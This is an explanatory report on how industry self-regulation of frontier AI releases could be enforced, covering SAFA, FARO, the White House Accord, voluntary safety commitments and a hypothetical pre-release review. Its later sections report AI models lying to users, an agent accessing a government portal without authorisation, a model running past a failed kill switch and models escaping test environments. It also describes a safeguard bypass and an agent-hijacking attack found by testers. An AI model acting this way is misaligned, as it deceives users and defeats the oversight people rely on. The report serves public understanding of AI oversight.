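# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI releases: how it could be enforced and whether it works

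## What an industry body for AI releases would do

Under industry self-regulation, an industry's members, or a body they fund, write and enforce its rules. Film studios, comic-book publishers, stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators have tried it. In 2026, three developers of the most capable AI systems, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, started work on a private body to set safety standards for new models. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House.

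The plans cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each plan sets its own threshold for what counts. A developer is a company that trains frontier models and decides when to release them, and a release makes a model available outside that company. Some developers release a model as a service, which they can later switch off. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and nobody can recall it afterward.

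One test of any self-regulation scheme is who, if anyone, could stop a developer from releasing a finished model that fails a safety standard rival developers accept.

In the summer of 2026 the US government could restrict AI releases, but it had no settled rules for doing so. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case generated code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed the severity and showed that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that Anthropic said followed no rules or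 protocol, the South African news site TechCentral reported.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials improvised again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was claiming that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Axios counted only two cases, which is less than "regularly" suggests, and ARI was promoting its own federal blueprint. Still, the developers were not free to release whatever they liked when they made their plans. A standards body offers them, among other things, a published test in place of a sudden order.

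### Three forms of self-regulation

The simplest form of self-regulation is a company's own policy, such as Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The developer writes down which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, then judges for itself whether it has followed the policy. Under such a policy, only the developer's managers and directors can stop a release, and they can also rewrite the policy.

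Several companies can pay for a private body that writes one standard for all of them, with no government agency supervising it. The body can take any action against its members that they agreed to when they joined, but it has no power over a company that never joined or that resigns before a ruling. It is much more powerful with the help of a chokepoint, a business that products must pass through to reach buyers, such as a cinema chain, a wholesaler or a cloud provider.

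The AI industry already has an unsupervised body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 to work on frontier safety and standards. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it. Members use the Forum to share information and agree on good practice, but it does not decide whether a member may release a model.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In a supervised SRO, a government agency can approve, change or overturn the body's rules and decisions. Nearly every AI proposal cites the example of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes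 and enforces rules, monitors markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, all under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot escape a penalty by resigning and continuing the same business.

### The enforcement chain

Between writing a rule and stopping a release lie six steps.

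1. Membership settles whom the rules bind. If joining is optional, the developer with the most to hide has the best reason to stay out.
2. The members need a standard that a model can fail. "Take cyber risk seriously" is too vague. A named test, with a result above which no release may go ahead, would do.
3. Somebody has to review the model against the standard. This must happen before release if the aim is to prevent harm, and above all for open-weight models. The reviewer needs access, time and computing power.
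4. Detection deals with whatever review misses. A developer might submit one version and release another, or keep quiet about an accident, and the body will only learn of it through inspections, incident reports or whistleblowers.
5. A sanction is any penalty for breaking the rules, from published criticism to fines, suspension and expulsion. It has to cost the developer more than waiting would have done, which is a lot to ask when rivals are about to launch.
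6. An appeal lets the developer argue that the decision was wrong. An internal appeal stays within the body that made the decision; a supervised SRO can also allow a further appeal to the agency above it.

Good tests or heavy fines don't make up for gaps elsewhere in an industry body's process. Without sanctions, even excellent tests lead only to advice, and heavy fines give members a reason to leave if membership is optional. Most serious proposals therefore also rely on a government backstop, a public authority that can act, or credibly threaten to act, if self-regulation fails.

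### From FARO to a stalled executive order

The idea of copying FINRA moved from legal commentary to the White House in about five months. Thomas (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, says he proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) in April. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure.

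Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it together. FARO would set safety standards for the most advanced models, while existing laws, suitably adapted, would cover everyday AI applications. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that by sorting risks into special and familiar ones, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

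The plan's enforcement is weak. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced it on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). He summarised FARO's job as setting standards and verifying "independent, voluntary audits", so a developer that expects to fail an audit can decline to have one. The bodies Google lists as precedents have very different powers, so the list doesn't settle how FARO would enforce its standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which works under the federal energy regulator, can fine power companies that break its reliability standards. State bar associations answer to state supreme courts, which can disbar lawyers. Doctors may decline to join the American Medical Association, and state medical boards decide who practises. FARO could keep a model off the market or make its release very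 expensive if it were built like the electricity body, but not if it were built like the medical association.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-backed standards body to prepare for artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He argued that such a system is probably only a few years away. The body would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology and for deceptive or autonomous behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing.

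Hassabis's plan has two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. A developer whose model did badly could still release it, though its reputation would suffer. Once the testing protocol had proved effective, "formalisation could quickly follow", and frontier models "would be required to pass it to be deployed in the US market". This second stage would create a power to block releases, which would have to come from the state. The requirement would cover every frontier model, open or closed and whatever its country of origin, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted.

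Hassabis was counting on prestige to get laboratories to take part during the voluntary stage. He told Axios that being tested would show that a laboratory matters. That may motivate a newcomer seeking recognition, but it is a weaker motive for a company already recognised as a frontier developer, and weaker still for one about to lose a launch date. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis did not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit their models, some of which they publish as open weights. It also noted that his body would not take away Washington's export-control powers, so an administration could still act outside the protocol, as it had over Fable 5.

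Rivals nevertheless welcomed the essay within a day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft called it important, Sam Altman of OpenAI signalled support, and Musk thought it "a good starting point for discussions". *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) also lists the Block co-founder Jack Dorsey and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya among those who welcomed it.

In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) named Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Hassabis and Senator Dave McCormick among the backers of a "FINRA for frontier-AI". The Treasury's reported plan would have placed the new body under the SEC, which already supervises FINRA. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as considering such a body.

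The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort had stalled by the end of that month. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the stall to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations can be true, and both come from the same report by the technology news outlet The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

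### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies carried on without a supervisor. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information published the original report on the plan, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, nine days later. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

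SAFA's planned work falls mostly in the middle of the enforcement chain. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also specify how each developer should carry out its existing voluntary safety commitments, which could make some of them specific enough for a model to fail.

The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but part of the group doubts that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Some members want SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work.

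Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but 李 reported that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round, and that SAFA's standards might reach them later if their models became capable enough. The first round would then leave out Meta, the large US developer whose chief executive most openly rejects joint standards, and many open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and shut open-weight developers out of writing the rules.

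The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until the end of June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR; and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar, but the Wallstreetcn article says the group had not yet formally contacted some of the candidates. Krishnan would be a striking choice because he had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

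The companies have not set out any enforcement powers for SAFA, as Stan noted. No public plan describes what SAFA would do to a member that released a failing model, or how that member could appeal. As far as is publicly known, SAFA could tell a developer that its model had failed, and the developer could still release it. The founders may yet write penalties into the membership terms. An online aggregator reported in October that SAFA had launched, but by early December neither the companies nor any established news outlet had confirmed the launch.

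### The White House Accord

Five days after the SAFA report, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. With the Accord, he turned to what he called "self-policing". In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interpreted this as a change of direction.

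Each company agreed to four layers of control. First, it will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive both their reports and make sure someone acts on them.

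In the test case, an auditor finds that a model's safeguards do not work and tells the board committee. The committee can hold the model back, but if it chooses not to, no other body under the Accord can overrule it. Even with outside auditing, the arrangement is still a company policy, written in similar words by six companies. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the document sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. The signers did promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could lead to a shared standard. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. For now, the commitments are voluntary. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described them as "morally binding" and that the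 White House announced no means of enforcing them.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of its subsidiary xAI, and the White House announced dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. Outsiders can check whether companies meet several of these deadlines, such as the one for hiring auditors. The deadlines all concern setting up offices and procedures, and none requires a company to put a particular model through a particular test before releasing it.

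### Who should hold the power to stop a release

The heads of the three companies behind SAFA agree on more than their competing proposals suggest. Axios reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and all want a US-led body that can set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it judges too dangerous. They disagree mainly about who should hold that authority.

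Hassabis proposes that an industry-funded body oversee frontier AI releases under government supervision. The argument for this is that federal rulemaking is slow, models change within months, and an agency on public-sector pay has trouble hiring people who understand them. The Washington Examiner thought a FINRA-style body might suit frontier AI for these reasons, even though a year earlier it had published a case for abolishing FINRA as "an administrative state inside the administrative state".

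Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. His company is nonetheless helping to plan SAFA and has signed the Accord, which is consistent if he regards both as stopgaps. His position is also closer to Hassabis's than it appears, because Hassabis's second stage needs legal compulsion too. They disagree about who should decide that a model has failed, and about whether legal compulsion should wait until a voluntary protocol has proved effective.

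OpenAI has backed several proposals at once. In June it published *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which urged Congress to base a national law on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Altman then supported Hassabis's body, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the government to create formal standards and a regulator.

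Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. In Meta's view, no single entity, private or public, should govern AI, and each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The Accord fits that view because it leaves every decision inside the company. Zuckerberg signed it and called it a start. Huang also signed, saying that innovation and safety do not conflict. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed predictions that AI could destroy humanity as "not grounded on science". If that is right, there is little reason to give anyone a veto over releases. Trump defended self-policing on practical grounds, telling reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard for an outsider to get into them.

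Others accept the need for rules but distrust the people writing them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable towards the Accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but listed questions it leaves open.

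Critics who reject self-policing outright begin with its lack of penalties. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, compared the proposed standards body with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee on banking. He said both worked because non-compliance had real consequences. Under voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the companies make the risky decisions and the public bears the consequences. His objection would apply even to a well-run SAFA with an honest auditor, if its members could gain more by releasing early than they would lose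 by breaking its rules.

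## How developers treated promises nobody enforced

Developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, and for most of that time nobody could penalise them for breaking one. SAFA's members would be in roughly the same position if it launched without penalties. The record is mixed. The largest developers disclosed a good deal about their models and wrote down safety policies. But by mid-2026 four of them had weakened their promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, which was the most demanding promise in those policies. In August and September, two of the four still stopped some of their work.

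### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated images and audio, report what each model could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

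The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that fails its tests. A developer could red-team a model, find that it helped users with biological weapons, report the result and still release the model. The first version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a model that matched GPT-4 fell outside the testing promise. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and nobody to monitor compliance. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

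The promise to hold back a model came in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, assess its models against them before release, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If it could not keep the risk below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

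The Seoul commitments therefore called for standards that a model could fail, but each developer wrote its own standard and judged its own models against it. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them. They also allow a company's approach to any of their eight paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to deploy, to "evolve" as the science changes, provided the company gives its reasons publicly.

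Four developers also agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Most leading developers gave the institute access to new models over the following two years. No law required them to, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes as a first for a major model.

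### What companies could show they had done

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

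The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them made no image or audio models and so passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

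Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The 17% figure must be correct, because the average cannot exceed 21% with eleven zeros and no full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

These scores measure disclosure. A company might protect its weights very well and say nothing about it, and there are good security reasons to say little. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights barely applied to them. Elsewhere the scoring was generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption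 on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes guidance that helps its members carry out such commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members are also the big developers with the most staff and public attention, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the earliest signatories, who also scored well, already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Nobody measured what the companies were doing before they signed, so it is unclear whether membership raised their scores.

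### The safety frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. By November 2025 there were twenty signatories, and eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai).

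*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

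The documents are weakest on the commitments that would constrain the companies. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without a measurable test. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Ten of the twelve set out a reasonable procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but most of those left the chief executive wide discretion over the result.

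OpenAI comes closest to having someone who could overrule management. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, but a board committee oversees them, and the board can reverse their decision. At Anthropic, a designated officer approves training and release decisions, and an outside trust receives the safety reports before a model is released. Google DeepMind has not made clear which internal body, if any, could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

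The newest independent scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the pauses of August and September. The table shows its grades for safety frameworks beside the results of the two earlier studies. The middle column gives each framework's score for governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them and who audits them.

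| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Governance in its framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 12% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 15% | C- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 25% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 21% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 7% | not graded |
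| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D |
| Mistral | did not sign | no framework | F |

The columns use different scales, so a score that falls from left to right doesn't mean that a company got worse. Google could document most of what it had promised the White House, but its framework had almost nothing on who could challenge a decision to release. All three columns depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify their claims, and its index gives companies credit for answering its survey.

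### Pledges that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known promise to stop. The company described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A new version dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, on conditions that include what its competitors are doing.

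Anthropic's stated reason was that it made little sense "to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). A developer that stops alone loses customers, and then perhaps the investors who would fund its next model. Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice.

That goes too far. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and accepted the losses, but decided they would be too high. A pledge to stop is only needed when stopping would bring losses, so withdrawing it because of them removes most of its value. A better defence is that a lone pause might protect nobody if a less careful rival released an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. This could well be true in a close race, but it depends on how close the rival is and how dangerous its model would be. Under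 a company policy, the company that wants to release judges both.

The Seoul text, which Anthropic had signed, has no exception for competition. On a plain reading, the promise not to deploy applies whatever other developers do. Anthropic can answer that the same text lets approaches evolve if the company explains why, and Anthropic did explain its change. Other developers have been less open. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks appeared to have become weaker between versions without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders could hardly tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

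OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, states in advance that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticised the framework for leaving room for changes "contingent upon competitor behaviors". This condition is easier to observe than the progress of a rival's research, because a release is public. But if several developers have similar clauses, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their policies at once. Stelling and colleagues gave a similar warning about companies that measure their own risk against their competitors'.

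The same index found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly charges that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each "walked back or worked around" their own commitments, with no outside standard to prevent it. Anthropic's change is not in dispute, though ARI has an interest in stressing the failures.

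Stricter disclosure laws alone would not fix this. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a commitment only to consider doing something is hard to violate.

### The pauses of 2026 and the model OpenAI shelved

The best evidence of voluntary restraint comes from the most recent cases. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic also paused some of its training. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to replace GPT-6 Astra weeks after that model's launch. In internal tests, the new version had proved adept at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance the model's persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Fladgate called this a rare case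 of a developer halting a release over safety.

This case also shows that a developer can stop a finished model that fails a safety standard. OpenAI held the model back even though no law required it to and the company had a commercial reason to release it.

The pauses also went beyond what the companies had promised. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in July that they all set the same condition, which was that developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop together on terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first. Within weeks, OpenAI stopped some training without any such agreement. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage alone, although it was a much smaller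 step than halting frontier development.

It is hard to say how much of this was the companies' own caution, because the decisions followed several public incidents. The Australian prime minister disclosed on 23 September that in June an OpenAI agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal. Days later OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies. On 20 September an automated kill switch had failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Google, Meta and Anthropic also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, another release that went wrong could have harmed the company far more than a delay would.

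Zuckerberg argued that month that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. The Astra decision fits his argument, since fear of a scandal is one of those incentives. But the same incentives existed before the incidents and did not prevent them. They seem to have worked best once the public was watching, which would be too late if the first serious accident were irreversible.

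How much a company gives up by holding back a release also matters. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it gave up the update. A company that shelved its only competitive model while a rival was launching one would be sacrificing much more, and there is no example of that yet. Jain also described a judgement about balance, which another executive might make differently at another time.

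These cases also don't show how often developers hold back a model that fails. The public hears about a cancelled release when the company announces it, but may never learn of a bad internal result if the company releases the model anyway. Training pauses are even harder to check, because they happen inside the company, which decides what to stop and when to start again.

Some developers have begun to look for firmer arrangements. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses, with each promising not to keep the other's data. A contract would give either company grounds for a legal claim if the other refused access. But the proposed agreement covers only models already on sale, so it could expose a bad release but not prevent one. Amodei had meanwhile called on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman,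 Musk and Hassabis endorsed this.

### The Paris call

Developers made more promises on 9 November, when ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups also signed, including SaferAI, whose researchers had given the safety frameworks low marks.

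The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility for their part in the AI industry, and to share information and early warnings. The evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The directory could fix one weakness of the 2023 commitments, which left outsiders to search company websites for evidence of compliance.

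Accounts differ on the most important promise. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reports that the companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which relays the French presidency's account, reports that they undertake to provide mechanisms for interrupting their models. That version commits them to having a way to stop a model but is less specific about when to use it. Neither account mentions a test result that would keep a model off the market.

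The French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The United States and China have not signed. Meta and Google have not signed either, so only two of the three companies planning SAFA have joined, though the call remains open to new signatories. Mistral signed, but it had also signed in Seoul in 2024, and it still had not published the safety framework it promised there when the Future of Life Institute graded it two years later.

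## Reviewing an AI model before release

Neither the United States nor Britain has a scheme that reviews every frontier model before release and binds the developer to the verdict, but parts of one exist. Government institutes test the models that developers choose to submit, outside researchers criticise some developers' safety reports, and two detailed American proposals describe most of what is missing. This section uses an imaginary model to show how the parts would fit together.

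### One model, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to finish training Heron, a model that can work on software for hours without supervision. Training takes 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure how much computing went into a model. The developer plans to start selling access in six weeks.

Heron needs a review only if the computation used to train it passes a threshold. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes 10²⁶ operations, and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* uses the same figure, so Heron qualifies under both. The reviewer depends on the developer to report the operation count honestly and early. ARI's definition therefore includes a model still in training if the developer intends to pass the threshold. A developer might also try to avoid review by splitting the work among several companies,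 so Thomas would allow case-by-case designation of firms "plainly structured to evade the rules".

The developer then gives notice and hands Heron over. The reviewer needs the version customers will use and another with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both versions from OpenAI, along with the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Even with all this, Heron's reviewer will finish only some of the tests if the model arrives a week before launch, and the developer will lose money for every day it waits for the rest.

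The developer gives the reviewer the model along with its own test results, a description of the safeguards, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewer can check whether that argument holds, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls confirmation, or run new tests using its own methods. Even confirmation can expose weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR found problems with the sample size, the questions and the framing. METR could publish its criticism, but Heron's reviewer would also need the authority to send weak evidence back before the launch.

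The reviewer then runs its own tests. For cyber risk, testers give Heron tools and a copy of a company network and see whether it can break in. For biology, they ask whether it could help someone with modest training past the hard steps of producing a dangerous pathogen. Completing that experiment would be too dangerous, so testers use questions and harmless substitute tasks, but a badly chosen substitute can hide a real danger. For autonomy, they give Heron long tasks to do unsupervised and watch whether it exceeds its permissions, conceals mistakes or interferes with monitoring. A question-and-answer test would miss most of what Heron can do, though many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

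The testers must also attack the safeguards, and their first assessment can be wrong. In 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers could not use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product but ran this attack on the version already on sale.

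Now the reviewer has to reach a verdict. Say that Heron is little help with biology and behaves well on long tasks, but can break into the test network once its safeguards are off. If the safeguards withstand attack, the reviewer could allow release on the condition that only vetted security firms get the full cyber capabilities. If testers get past the safeguards in an afternoon, it could order repairs and a retest. It would refuse release if the developer had no safeguard that worked. (Had Heron failed to break in at all, it could simply go on sale.)

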